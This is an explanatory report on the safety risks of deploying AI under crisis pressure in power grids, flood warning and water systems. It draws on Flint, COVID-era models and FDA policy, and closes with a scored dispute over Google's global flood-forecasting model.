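# Safety risks of AI deployed urgently in power grids, flood warning and water systems

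## What does AI do in power grids, flood warning and water systems?

The people who run power grids, flood warning services and water utilities rely on a constant stream of measurements to decide which power stations to run, whom to warn and how much chlorine to add. The artificial intelligence (AI) used in this work is mostly software that learns patterns from past measurements instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Much of it makes predictions, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the height of a river. Some of it suggests what to do, and some changes the settings of physical equipment directly.

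Engineers call the computers and controllers that monitor and move pumps, valves and circuit breakers *operational technology*, as distinct from the office systems that handle bills and email. Mistakes in operational technology can be much more serious than a billing error, because a wrong command to a breaker can black out a hospital. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, lists dangers including models that gradually stop matching the process they describe and AI that bypasses a safety procedure.

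### From a forecast to a dispatch instruction

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to equal consumption from second to second. Keeping the two equal is called *grid balancing*, and frequency shows how well it is working. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes all the generators on a network as one large machine turning in step, normally at 60 cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, the machine slows down. If it slows too far, automatic relays start disconnecting customers to protect the rest of the system.

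The decision to run a particular power station starts days in advance. Dispatchers and engineers at CAISO, California's grid operator, start reviewing simulated power flows on the evening four days before the power is needed, and they have until 8:30 a.m. the day before to finish, according to CAISO's operating procedure *Day-Ahead Market* (2026). Software then matches generators' offers to forecast demand, and early that afternoon CAISO posts an hour-by-hour schedule.

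Solar and wind output does not always match the schedule, so CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), the market's rulebook, provides for repeated corrections. Every fifteen minutes, software works out which quick-starting plants to switch on or off. Every five minutes, another run calculates how much each plant should produce next, and the result is sent as a *dispatch instruction*. These runs use updated forecasts and a *state estimator*, software that computes the present condition of the grid from incomplete measurements. The five-minute run begins about seven and a half minutes before the interval it covers. A *control room operator*, the person on shift who monitors the grid and has authority to change its settings, reviews the result before the instructions are sent.

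Below that timescale, no person reviews the adjustments. Governors on the generators respond within seconds, much as cruise control does in a car, and central software measures the grid every two to six seconds and adjusts plants' output up or down. This is conventional automation, and engineers can write down in advance what it will do. For example, according to NERC, a governor with a typical setting will try to use its generator's full output to counter a frequency error of 3 hertz. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through an *inverter*, a software-controlled device with no heavy spinning mass behind it. Inverters can imitate the steadying effect of that mass, with varying success.

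### From rainfall to an evacuation

A flood forecast starts with the rain that gauges and radar have measured and the rain that a weather model predicts. A hydrological model uses this rainfall to calculate the flow at points along the river. A second model uses the flow to map the land that will flood. Forecasters at a public agency compare the predicted water level with thresholds for that stretch of river and decide whether to issue a warning. Evacuation is usually a separate decision for a local authority or the emergency services, and residents then decide for themselves whether to leave.

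Google's public system has the same two-model core. It predicts river floods up to seven days ahead and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, according to *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026), an interview with the researcher who leads the work. Forecasts can also trigger aid without an evacuation order. The charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to send cash to families in Kogi, Nigeria, before the water rose.

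The deadliest floods develop in much less than seven days. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) cites World Meteorological Organization figures that attribute about 85% of flood deaths to flash floods, which typically come within six hours of heavy rain. A 24-hour warning of a flash flood therefore depends on predicting rain that has not fallen yet. Forecasters who wait for gauges to confirm the rain may have only a few hours left, including the time needed for evacuation.

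Planners describe the size of a flood by its *return period*, the average interval between floods at least that large. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and roughly a one in four chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

### From a sensor reading to a chemical dose

In a water system, an AI model can predict the right dose of a treatment chemical from sensor readings, or plan pumping so that storage tanks fill when electricity is cheap. A treatment plant measures the cloudiness, acidity, temperature and flow of the incoming water. Cloudy water needs a coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together so that they settle or stick in a filter, and then a disinfectant, often chlorine, in a dose high enough to kill germs but low enough to leave the water safe to drink. Operators have traditionally chosen the coagulant dose from small trials in laboratory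 jars and from experience with the same source, and a controller then runs the dosing pump at that rate. Farther along, other controllers start and stop pumps to keep the storage tanks between an upper and a lower limit.

NERC explains grid frequency to newcomers by comparing it to the water level in a utility's tanks. In a real water system, a full tank takes time to empty, so an operator often has time to notice a bad pump setting. But a bad chemical dose does not show in the tank level, so someone has to detect it with another sensor or a laboratory sample. If the model chose the dose using a faulty sensor, that sensor cannot reveal the mistake.

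### Forecasting, recommending, acting

US law defines AI as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity networks, uses this definition. Predictions, recommendations and decisions also form a workable scale for describing what AI does in power grids, flood warning and water systems.

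| Level | Power grid | Flood warning | Water | Room for a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts | Tomorrow's solar output | River flow in three days | Tomorrow's water demand | Often hours or days, before anyone decides |
| AI recommends | Which plants to turn up | A draft warning for one district | A coagulant dose for approval | Often minutes, between the proposal and the command |
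| AI acts | Opens a breaker | Sends alerts to phones | Changes the speed of a dosing pump | Limits set beforehand, or an override afterwards |

Under the California timetable, staff have far less time to review results closer to real time. They have about two and a half days to look over the early studies for the day-ahead schedule. For a five-minute dispatch, they have whatever remains of seven and a half minutes after the software finishes, and a new result arrives 144 times in a twelve-hour shift. Automatic control acts too fast for a person to review each action first.

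A forecast can still affect equipment with little scrutiny. Under CAISO's rules, the five-minute forecast for a solar or wind plant goes into the dispatch calculation and, within the limits of the network, sets the plant's instruction. The operator reviews the dispatch as a whole, and the rules do not provide for separate approval of each forecast. The checks between a model and the equipment therefore matter, as well as the model's nominal level.

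How quickly an AI tool must respond also depends on its physical job. Stewart and colleagues note that a tool that detects a falling power line to prevent a wildfire cannot tolerate delay, while grid planning can. Human checks are therefore hardest to fit into the jobs where AI's speed is most valuable. They rank the consequences of an AI system failing or being attacked as lowest for predictive maintenance and highest for autonomous grid control.

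Grid operators have mostly kept AI at the lower levels of autonomy. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. The operators surveyed preferred software in an advisory role. Exceptions include a Louisiana utility whose system automatically reroutes power around faults.

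Three kinds of software sit behind these uses, and they go wrong differently:

- **Forecasting models** learn from past cases in which the outcome is known, for instance years of weather readings paired with electricity demand. Their typical failure is a wrong number.
- **Learned controllers** find a strategy by trial and error, usually in a simulator that rewards good results and penalises bad ones. They can fail when the real network behaves differently from the simulated one.
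- **Language-model assistants** learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text, so they can summarise outage reports or suggest a next step. They can give fluent advice that the physics of the grid does not support.

In August 2025, the Texas grid operator ERCOT already used forecasting models, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The review listed language models only as a possibility, and criticized them for lacking safety guardrails and not being adapted to physical principles. Still, the possible uses included advising operators during emergencies on load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the grid running. ERCOT's reasons for interest included extreme weather and a shortage of workers.

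### Climate change and the pressure on operators

Climate change makes all these tools more appealing. Warmer air holds more water vapour, about 7% more per degree Celsius, so the heaviest downpours get heavier and flood services need earlier and more local warnings. Droughts and storms also change the quality of the river water that utilities have to treat. CSIS reports that service interruptions on the US grid have risen over a decade, driven particularly by extreme events. Efforts to cut emissions add solar and wind plants, whose output depends on the weather, and ERCOT argues that older forecasting methods, which rely on historical data and linear models, fail to capture the resulting complex patterns.

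Machine learning also relies on historical data. A model trained on thirty summers has few or no examples of the conditions in a summer hotter than all of them, so its predictions for one are *extrapolation*, meaning predictions for conditions outside the range of its training data. A flood that engineers labelled a 100-year event from twentieth-century records may now come more often. Stewart and colleagues list as an operational risk that models trained on past data may fail when grid conditions change. Retraining helps with gradual change, but it cannot supply examples of an event that has never happened. The weather that makes an operator want the tool can therefore also create conditions in which nobody has tested it. Older statistical methods have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to simply keep using them.

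AI also adds to the pressure on grid operators by using electricity. CSIS forecasts that demand from US data centres will grow from 4 gigawatts to 84 by 2030. Stewart and colleagues note that these loads follow computing activity instead of the weather or the time of day, which makes them hard to plan for.

### What counts as urgent deployment

*Urgent deployment* means putting a system into operational use on a timetable set by a crisis, with planned tests or reviews shortened, skipped or waived. A utility that buys a fully tested forecasting tool the week after a storm does not meet this definition, because it has given up no safeguard. Stewart and colleagues describe energy vendors "racing to deploy" AI in their products, with early adopters bearing the consequences of poor implementations. This becomes urgent deployment only when a crisis leads an operator to accept the product before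 its planned checks are complete.

The simplest way to deploy AI urgently is to shorten testing. Stewart and colleagues recommend starting in *shadow mode*, in which the system runs on live data for some months but controls nothing. Operators then approve each of its recommendations, and the system acts alone only after it has met clear targets. Cutting the trial from months to weeks reduces the data collected and can leave out seasonal conditions, such as an August heatwave if the trial ends in May.

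*Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the closing report on an AI solar forecast from Britain's national grid operator, NESO, covers three years and nine months of work, with repeated feedback from control room engineers. The forecast now informs how much reserve capacity the operator buys, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). During the project, small pieces of the code broke because of the leap year, a fault that a few weeks' trial would probably have missed. However, much of the time went on research and waiting for data, so the project is a poor guide to how long testing alone must take.

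In the second form, an operator or regulator waives an approval. The developers may have run every test they planned, but nobody outside the project, including regulators and the utility's own safety engineers, has had the chance to review the results and refuse approval.

The third form is easy to miss because the test plan and approvals can look intact on paper. Experienced staff have left, the software has replaced them, or a few of them are covering too many desks during an emergency. The review still takes place, but the reviewer no longer knows the plant well enough to spot a strange recommendation, or has no time to look. Staff with the right skills are scarce even without a crisis. ERCOT admitted that few of its staff were ready to develop and use machine-learning tools, and NESO recorded that high turnover in its forecasting team had hampered communication with the developers. Stewart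 and colleagues add that automation can erode the skills operators need when the AI is unavailable or wrong, so a tool brought in to cover a staff shortage may leave a utility with fewer people able to check it.

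## Does a crisis really shorten testing and oversight?

It is a plausible hypothesis that in a crisis, the people in charge of a grid, flood service or waterworks accept less testing and weaker supervision than they would in a calm year. Supporting it requires evidence that someone dropped a check they had planned or that the rules normally required; signs of hurry are not enough. The well-documented cases come from medicine and from a water plant that did not use AI. The present-day examples below of AI in power, flood warning and water show pressure, but none shows a dropped test.

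### How safeguards wear away

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wanted to know why organisations with several layers of protection still had disasters. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes everyday work as moving within three limits: beyond one, the organisation runs out of money; beyond another, staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

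Inside that space, people constantly vary how they do their jobs. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random motion of gas molecules, and on its own it would not move the work in any particular direction. But managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the unsafe edge. A safety campaign counters them only while someone keeps it going.

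Overlapping protections make the drift hard to notice. If a plant has four safeguards and someone skips one, nothing visible happens, because the other three still work. Suppose a water plant requires a laboratory sample to confirm each chemical dose that an AI model recommends. In a busy week, an operator approves two doses without the sample, and the water is fine. A few months later, staff take samples only when a dose looks odd. Meanwhile, the maintenance team has put off recalibrating a sensor because it expects the laboratory to catch any error, and the operators are relying on that sensor to be accurate.

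Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to save money or time, and none could see the combined effect. By then, an ordinary slip was enough to capsize the ferry. Rasmussen doubted that extra safety margins would last under this kind of pressure. He preferred to show people the limits of safe operation and let them practise working near those limits.

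Rasmussen's account describes slow drift under commercial competition, and a public flood service has no competitors. A crisis plausibly strengthens both pressures at once, since money and staff time run short together, but this extends his argument and he did not test it. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift. The modellers had built Rasmussen's pressures into it, so the result shows that his account is internally consistent but is little evidence of how real utilities behave.

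A safety check can also remain in place but stop affecting decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a booster rocket, killing seven astronauts. NASA already knew about the problem with the seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch, they lacked the data to convince managers that launching was unsafe.

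Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Each time an anomaly passes without disaster, the organisation treats it as a little more normal. It happened again with Columbia, the shuttle NASA lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003), foam may have come off on every mission. Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The equivalent in an AI trial would be a team that records several breaches of the forecast's error limit as known behaviour and carries on.

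Vaughan's work also suggests that urgency alone doesn't explain weakened safeguards. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from the US health-research agency AHRQ's PSNet, notes that Vaughan identified two causes of the launch besides the schedule pressure that many people blamed: knowledge stuck in separate parts of the organisation, and a culture of explaining away unwelcome test results. If that is right, an organisation can lose its safeguards without any crisis, and removing the deadline would fix only part of the problem.

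Fear of blame may also shorten testing. If a manager holds back a flood model for more testing and a flood then kills people, everyone can see that the model was missing. Harm from a skipped test may come years later or never, and investigators may struggle to trace it. On this account, a manager who wants to avoid blame will deploy early. Rasmussen supports part of this argument by explaining why skipping a safeguard has no immediate effect. His paper does not test the other part, the plausible assumption that delay attracts blame at once.

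### Flint's water plant, 2014

Flint, Michigan, had bought treated water from Detroit for decades. In 2014 the city was in a financial emergency, and a state-appointed manager ran it in place of its elected officials. The city planned to join a new pipeline from Lake Huron. Until the pipeline was ready, Flint would draw water from the Flint River and treat it at its own plant.

Mike Glasgow, the plant's laboratory and water quality supervisor, did not think the plant was ready. On April 17 he emailed the state's environmental regulator that if water went out in the next couple of weeks, "it will be against my direction". NewsChannel 5's *Official's email says shift to Flint River made too quickly* quotes the email, in which he asked for time to train more staff and update the monitoring plans. He also wrote that his superiors seemed to have their own agenda, according to Michigan Public's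 *Email says shift to Flint River made too quickly* (2016). The city switched to river water eight days later.

Glasgow, who knew the plant, had objected and been overruled, but an independent panel appointed by the governor agreed with him about the preparation. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) concluded that the water department "rushed unprepared" into running the plant full time, with too little staffing, training and upgrading. It also blamed the emergency-management law for removing the checks that come with public decision-making.

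It is less clear how much of this was due to the crisis. The most harmful omission was corrosion control, a chemical treatment that stops lead from dissolving out of old pipes. Glasgow later said that he had planned to use it but that a state engineer overruled him. According to the Associated Press' *Flint official state overruled plan for corrosion control*, the engineer told him that a year of water testing had to come first. Residents drank the water without corrosion control during that testing. The regulator has since acknowledged that it misread the rule. A few more months of preparation would have helped with training, but would not have got the chemical into the water while the regulator believed it could wait.

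The city had also created its own deadline. In a court brief against state and city officials (2016), community groups argued that Flint's contract with Detroit ended at least eighteen months before the pipeline was due, and that the emergency manager turned down Detroit's offer to negotiate a short-term deal. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, the city had a way to get more time and chose to save money instead.

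The harm took a long time to become known, as one would expect from the argument about blame. Residents complained about the colour and smell soon after the switch. But according to the brief, the city issued its first lead advisory seventeen months after the switch, on September 25, 2015, after outside researchers found high lead levels in tap water and a local paediatrician found that the share of children with elevated blood lead had nearly doubled. The Task Force found that state agencies had worked to discredit people who raised the alarm. Flint returned to Detroit water that October.

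### Prediction models and antibody tests in the pandemic

COVID-19 pushed researchers to build AI models quickly. In their review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) had found 66 models by April 2020 that estimated who had the disease or how ill a patient would become. They rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the data or methods could have made it look better than it was, and recommended none for use.

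For the much larger final update, in July 2022, Wynants and colleagues screened 126,978 titles and found 731 models or validations, which are tests of an existing model on different patients. They focused on the 606 that predicted who would fall ill or how the illness would progress. Of these, 29 had a low risk of bias, 545 had a high risk and 32 were unclear. The most common fault was too few patients, followed by poor or incomplete evaluation. A handful performed adequately, including Britain's QCovid models.

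The review also shows why independent trials matter. Researchers often score such models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the model separates patients perfectly. Among studies with a low risk of bias, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in the studies that developed the models, and from 0.56 to 0.78 on independent data. A utility that accepts a vendor's own figures and skips the local trial is relying on the kind of result that was higher in this review.

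AI models that read chest scans did worse. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) started with 2,212 studies, of which 415 looked relevant and 61 passed a quality screen. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Some papers compared scans of COVID-19 patients with scans of children who were healthy or had other illnesses, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. One paper's "external" test set contained the data used to train the algorithm.

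These numbers are good evidence of hasty research but weaker evidence of urgent deployment, because the reviewers counted papers, and a bad paper can harm patients only once a hospital acts on it. About four in ten of the newly developed models in the final Wynants review came in a form that a doctor could use, such as a web calculator, but the review does not count how many doctors used one. The totals also lack a comparison group of models from a calmer year, so they cannot show how much of the poor quality was due to the rush.

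The antibody tests fit the hypothesis better, because a regulator openly waived a review. In an emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical test on a "reasonable belief" that it may work, a lower standard than the "reasonable assurance" it normally requires. On March 16, 2020, the FDA went further for antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease in the past. It let manufacturers sell them without any authorisation if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the FDA and supplied certain information with each test.

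The FDA had reasons for allowing unreviewed antibody tests. The government's first diagnostic test had been unusable in many laboratories for weeks while no other test was authorised, which made the harm of strict review obvious. Antibody tests also seemed less risky, because doctors were not supposed to diagnose a current infection with them. Shah and Shuren (2020), both senior FDA officials at the time, add in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the FDA meant to restrict the unreviewed tests to laboratories with the expertise to evaluate them.

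By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, and by early May the FDA had reviewed 12. Some tests performed badly and others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. On May 4 the FDA told manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days. By November it had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed on the market, and officials later called the March policy "flawed".

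The restriction to expert laboratories failed partly because of people outside the FDA. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that government figures had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and that insurers had covered uses with no scientific support. Demand expanded the tests' use beyond the narrow one the FDA had approved. An AI tool that a grid operator adopts only for advice could also end up with a larger role than intended if managers start to treat its advice as the default.

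The audit also points to the extra work a crisis creates for reviewers, which neither Rasmussen nor Vaughan emphasises. The FDA's microbiology reviewers normally handle around 100 applications for laboratory tests a year. In the spring of 2020, the agency received more than 100 emergency requests a month for three months, and staff described most of them as poor. The agency waived review of antibody tests partly to save reviewers' time for diagnostic tests. A small safety team at a utility would face the same choice about what to review if several vendors offered it AI systems after a bad storm.

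The FDA reversed its policy after seven weeks, whereas Flint took about a year and a half to return to its old water supply. Independent checking probably explains much of the difference. The National Cancer Institute began testing antibody kits for the FDA, and an FDA official believed it was the first time the government had formally tested such products and used the results to regulate them. Politicians also criticised the FDA almost immediately over the skipped review. In Flint, the agency that should have been checking the decision defended it instead.

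This suggests that a skipped test takes longer to notice when outsiders can't easily check the result. If an electricity-demand forecast is wrong, the grid operator finds out the next day. A flood model's behaviour in a 100-year flood matters most, but it could go unchecked for decades.

### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

The clearest official demand for speed comes from the US Department of Energy. Its Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate research with AI, aims among other goals to make grid decisions "up to 20–100 times faster". The department's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) applies that one figure to planning, operations, security and interconnection, which is the process of approving a new power station or large customer before it joins the network.

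A hundredfold speed-up would have very different effects in those four areas. Planning studies take months, and a faster tool could improve safety by letting engineers examine many more cases before they build anything. An interconnection study is itself a safety check. AI could make it quicker without making it less thorough, or could produce an answer so quickly that nobody checks how it was reached. In operations, control room staff already have only a few minutes to review each dispatch, and faster decisions would leave them less time.

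So far the money has gone to research. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year Genesis project to build an AI model that simulates the effect of adding new loads, mainly for planning. The researchers hope to run a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second. People could examine only a tiny sample of those, so the software would have to select which ones they see. The department's target adds pressure, and the Brookhaven project is sensible research, but neither involves dropping a test or a review.

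Staffing is a more immediate problem at the US National Weather Service, which issues the country's flood warnings. It lost more than 500 employees in the first half of 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and early retirements, and some offices launched fewer weather balloons as a result. Later that year it got permission to hire again. The losses would lead to urgent deployment if the Weather Service used AI guidance to fill the gap and had nobody left with the time or experience to check it. The staffing figures are worrying because they mean fewer people are available to do such checks, but they are not evidence that this has happened, or that any trial was cancelled or approval waived.

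The United Nations' Early Warnings for All initiative, which Secretary-General António Guterres announced in 2022, aims to protect everyone on Earth with early warning systems by the end of 2027. Many of the countries with the weakest warning services have few river gauges and few forecasters. AI forecasts are attractive there because they are cheap to extend to new places.

The same conditions make an AI forecast hard to test. An agency learns little from running a flood model in shadow mode if it has no gauge to compare the forecasts with, and a trial that starts in 2027 may not include a serious flood before the deadline. Under a goal of covering everyone, a government also gets credit for having a system, whether or not anyone has measured how well it works locally. Still, the goal does not call for skipping evaluations, and a country with no warnings is not giving up an older, tested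 service. The initiative creates a temptation to skip testing, and finding out whether a government has done so would take country-by-country records of what was tested before launch.

### Why operators may hold back

Companies allowed to skip review in a crisis do not always do so. On the same day that the FDA waived review of antibody tests, it let commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests start selling before they had applied for authorisation, but few did. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not establish why. One company that did sell early reported that insurers would not pay for its test until it was authorised, and authorised tests also had some protection against lawsuits. Manufacturers of antibody and diagnostic tests faced the same emergency, so it is hard to explain their different behaviour by pressure alone. Companies have a reason to wait for review when payment and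 liability depend on it.

Utilities have similar reasons. A grid company gets little credit for adopting a forecasting tool a year early, but a lot of blame for a blackout. This is consistent with the low use of AI in daily operations that the International Energy Agency's survey found, and with the slow development of Britain's solar forecast.

That caution is evidence against the hypothesis, but it has limits. Companies may also use little AI because they lack the skills, as the Texas grid operator's experience suggests. The survey describes how companies generally behave, while the hypothesis is about how they behave under strain. Flint's water department also belonged to a cautious industry, and its water quality supervisor had warned in writing.

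The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, is a better counter-example because it has brought AI into forecasting while losing staff. NOAA has said that its AI weather models do not replace its physics-based ones, which calculate the weather from equations. Keeping both lets forecasters check one against the other, provided they have time, and leaves the older system available if the new one fails. It also costs more, so Rasmussen would expect it to come under pressure when budgets tighten.

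## How well do AI flood forecasts already in public use perform?

Google publishes flood forecasts on Flood Hub, a free website. Its river forecasts cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries, according to Zlydenko and Cohen. In 2026 a group of hydrologists argued in a journal that the evidence did not justify putting the system into use. They used Google's published data and code, so readers can trace the dispute to a few choices about how to score the forecasts.

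Flood Hub is not a clear case of urgent deployment. There is no sign that Google skipped a planned test, and its flood research began nearly a decade ago, according to Hunt. The dispute is about whether Google chose the tests that people relying on a flood warning would need.

### How the river model works

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of Google's global river model. The model predicts the daily flow at a chosen point on a river from the weather over that point's *basin*, all the land that drains to it.

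For each basin, the model takes in the past 365 days of weather, including rain, snowfall, temperature and sunlight, averaged over the basin. It also takes in a seven-day weather forecast and fixed facts about the basin, such as its geology. The model consists of two *long short-term memory* (LSTM) networks, a type of neural network that processes a sequence in order and keeps a memory of earlier steps. This memory helps with flood forecasting because the same storm causes a bigger flood when the ground is already wet or covered in melting snow. One network processes the past year and passes its memory to the other, which processes the forecast day by day.

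For each day, the model produces a range of possible flows, each with a probability. Nearing and colleagues took the middle value and averaged it over three separately trained copies of the model. They compared this average with a return-period threshold, such as the flow of a five-year flood, to decide whether it counted as a flood.

The model uses gauge readings of river flow only during training, as the correct answers it learns to predict. It does not take them as an input, so it can run on an *ungauged* river, where no instrument measures the flow. Conventional models need tuning to a long record from each river, which most of the world lacks. Only a few per cent of the world's basins have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to have less data.

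### The claims for ungauged rivers

Nearing and colleagues tested the model at 5,680 gauges. They hid a tenth of the gauges at a time, trained the model on the rest, and predicted the flow at the hidden ones. They also excluded the test years from the training data. Each hidden gauge therefore stood in for an ungauged river, but the researchers could check the predictions against its records.

The AI model's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physics-based service that the European Commission runs with Europe's weather forecasting centre. The model's accuracy on five-year floods was similar to or better than GloFAS's on one-year floods. For two-year floods, the model did better than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. For ten-year floods, it did better at 49% of gauges and at least as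 well at 76%.

If anything, the comparison favoured GloFAS, because its developers had tuned it using some of the same gauges. Staff from the European centre that operates GloFAS also co-wrote the paper, which makes deliberate bias against it unlikely.

The paper's abstract claimed more than the comparison showed. It described the model as achieving "reliability in predicting extreme riverine events" and reported that an operational system built on it already served more than 80 countries. But the largest floods in the published scores were ten-year floods, which occur on a given river about once a decade on average.

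### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A flood warning can be wrong in two ways, so forecasters need at least two measures. *Precision* is the share of warnings that a flood followed, and *recall* is the share of floods that had a correct warning:

- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of warnings followed by a flood) and recall (the share of floods preceded by a warning). It is low if either is low, so a service cannot score well by warning every day or by warning only when a flood is certain. For five-year floods, Nearing and colleagues' model averaged an F1 score of 0.21 in South America and 0.46 in the southwest Pacific.

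All three scores depend on what counts as a hit. Nearing and colleagues counted a hit when the modelled flow and the measured flow each crossed their own threshold within two days of each other. They calculated the threshold for measured flow from the river's measured history and the threshold for modelled flow from the model's simulated history.

Suppose a river's measured ten-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second. The model tends to underestimate this river's flow, so the ten-year flood in its simulated history is only 800. A storm then raises the river to 1,050, while the model predicts 850. Each flow exceeds its own ten-year threshold, so the forecast counts as a hit, even though 850 would not be a ten-year flood on the real river.

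### The reassessment

In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) changed these rules and scored the model again on 5,065 basins with gauges. They applied the same flood threshold, calculated from measured flows, to both the river's actual flows and the model's predictions, and required the predicted and actual floods to fall on the same day. They also added 50- and 100-year floods.

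Only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood in the data, too few for a meaningful score in each basin. Li and colleagues therefore pooled events from all basins and calculated one score for each flood size. Their results are all for *nowcasts*, estimates of today's flow from rain that has already fallen. Forecasts for later days should be less accurate.

| Flood size | Recall, original rules | Precision, original rules | Recall, strict rules | Precision, strict rules |
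|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the model catches 6 out of 100 floods of the 100-year size under the strict rules. Only 1% of its warnings are correct, so it issues about 600 warnings to catch those 6 floods, and about 594 of them are wrong. Because the 1% is rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,200 warnings. The F1 score is about 0.02. Under the original rules, the model catches 14 of the 100 floods and issues about 82 warnings, 68 of them wrong.

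Li and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of warnings that were wrong, which was 99%. In statistics, the term usually means the share of non-flood days on which a model wrongly predicts a flood. That share would be tiny here, because almost all days in the record are non-flood days. A reader who assumes the usual meaning would think that the model predicts a 100-year flood nearly every day.

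The model still outperformed GloFAS, whichever thresholds Li and colleagues used, but they object that GloFAS is a weak benchmark. It provides broad guidance across borders, while many countries issue warnings from models tuned to their own rivers, dams and climate. Outperforming GloFAS shows that the AI model is a better global model, which is useful where there is nothing else, but it does not show that its warnings are good enough to act on.

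Li and colleagues fit these complaints into a framework for deciding when a model is ready. Developers should follow good practice in building the model, evaluate it, test it in the setting where people will use it, and only then deploy it. During the evaluation, they should choose measures that match what users need, check how much the results depend on their own assumptions, and compare the model with the best system already in use in that setting. Independent reviewers should check the work throughout. Li and colleagues criticize Google's evaluation because it did not show how much the scores depended on the two-day window and the separate thresholds. They find no fault with the LSTM approach itself.

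### Is the strict scoring fair?

When Li and colleagues narrowed the time window to require a same-day match but kept the original thresholds, the typical F1 score for five-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

Same-day matching is a harsh test for a model that works in whole days. If a river crosses its threshold just before midnight and the model predicts the crossing just after, the forecast counts as a miss on one day and a false alarm on the next, so one small error lowers both recall and precision.

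But a two-day window is too generous for many rivers. Li and colleagues point out that a nowcast could report a flood today that happened two days earlier and still count as a hit under the original rules. They also note that Nearing and colleagues gave no reason for choosing two days. A late warning does more harm than an early one, and a day matters more on a small, steep river than on the lower Ganges. A fairer test would set the window by the size of the river and accept early warnings more readily than late ones. The model's score on such a test would probably fall between the two sets of results.

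A better argument for separate thresholds is that they correct for a model's consistent bias. If a model always runs 20% low on a river, a forecaster can issue a warning whenever the model passes its own ten-year level. This needs no gauge, so it works on the ungauged rivers that Google wants to reach. Li and colleagues accept that forecasters sometimes use this method. Separate thresholds can even count against the model. If the model's own threshold is 1,200 and the real one is 1,000, a perfect prediction of 1,100 counts as a miss.

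The number of warnings suggests that bias in the model explains much of the 1% precision. A model should exceed its own 100-year level about as rarely as the river exceeds the real one, and under the original rules there were about 82 warnings for every 100 floods. With real-world thresholds there were about 600, probably because the model's forecasts for some rivers are consistently too high and repeatedly exceed the real 100-year level. Because Li and colleagues pooled all the basins, a small number of such rivers could account for most of the false alarms. A service that used the model's own thresholds would not issue most of those 600 warnings.

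That defence does not hold for people who need to know how much water is coming. A dam operator has to compare the predicted flow with what the spillway can carry, and cannot do that if told only to expect "the largest flood in the model's simulated history". A map of which streets will flood also depends on the actual flow. Separate thresholds are therefore reasonable for scoring alerts that a river will be unusually high, but misleading for scoring forecasts of how large the flow will be.

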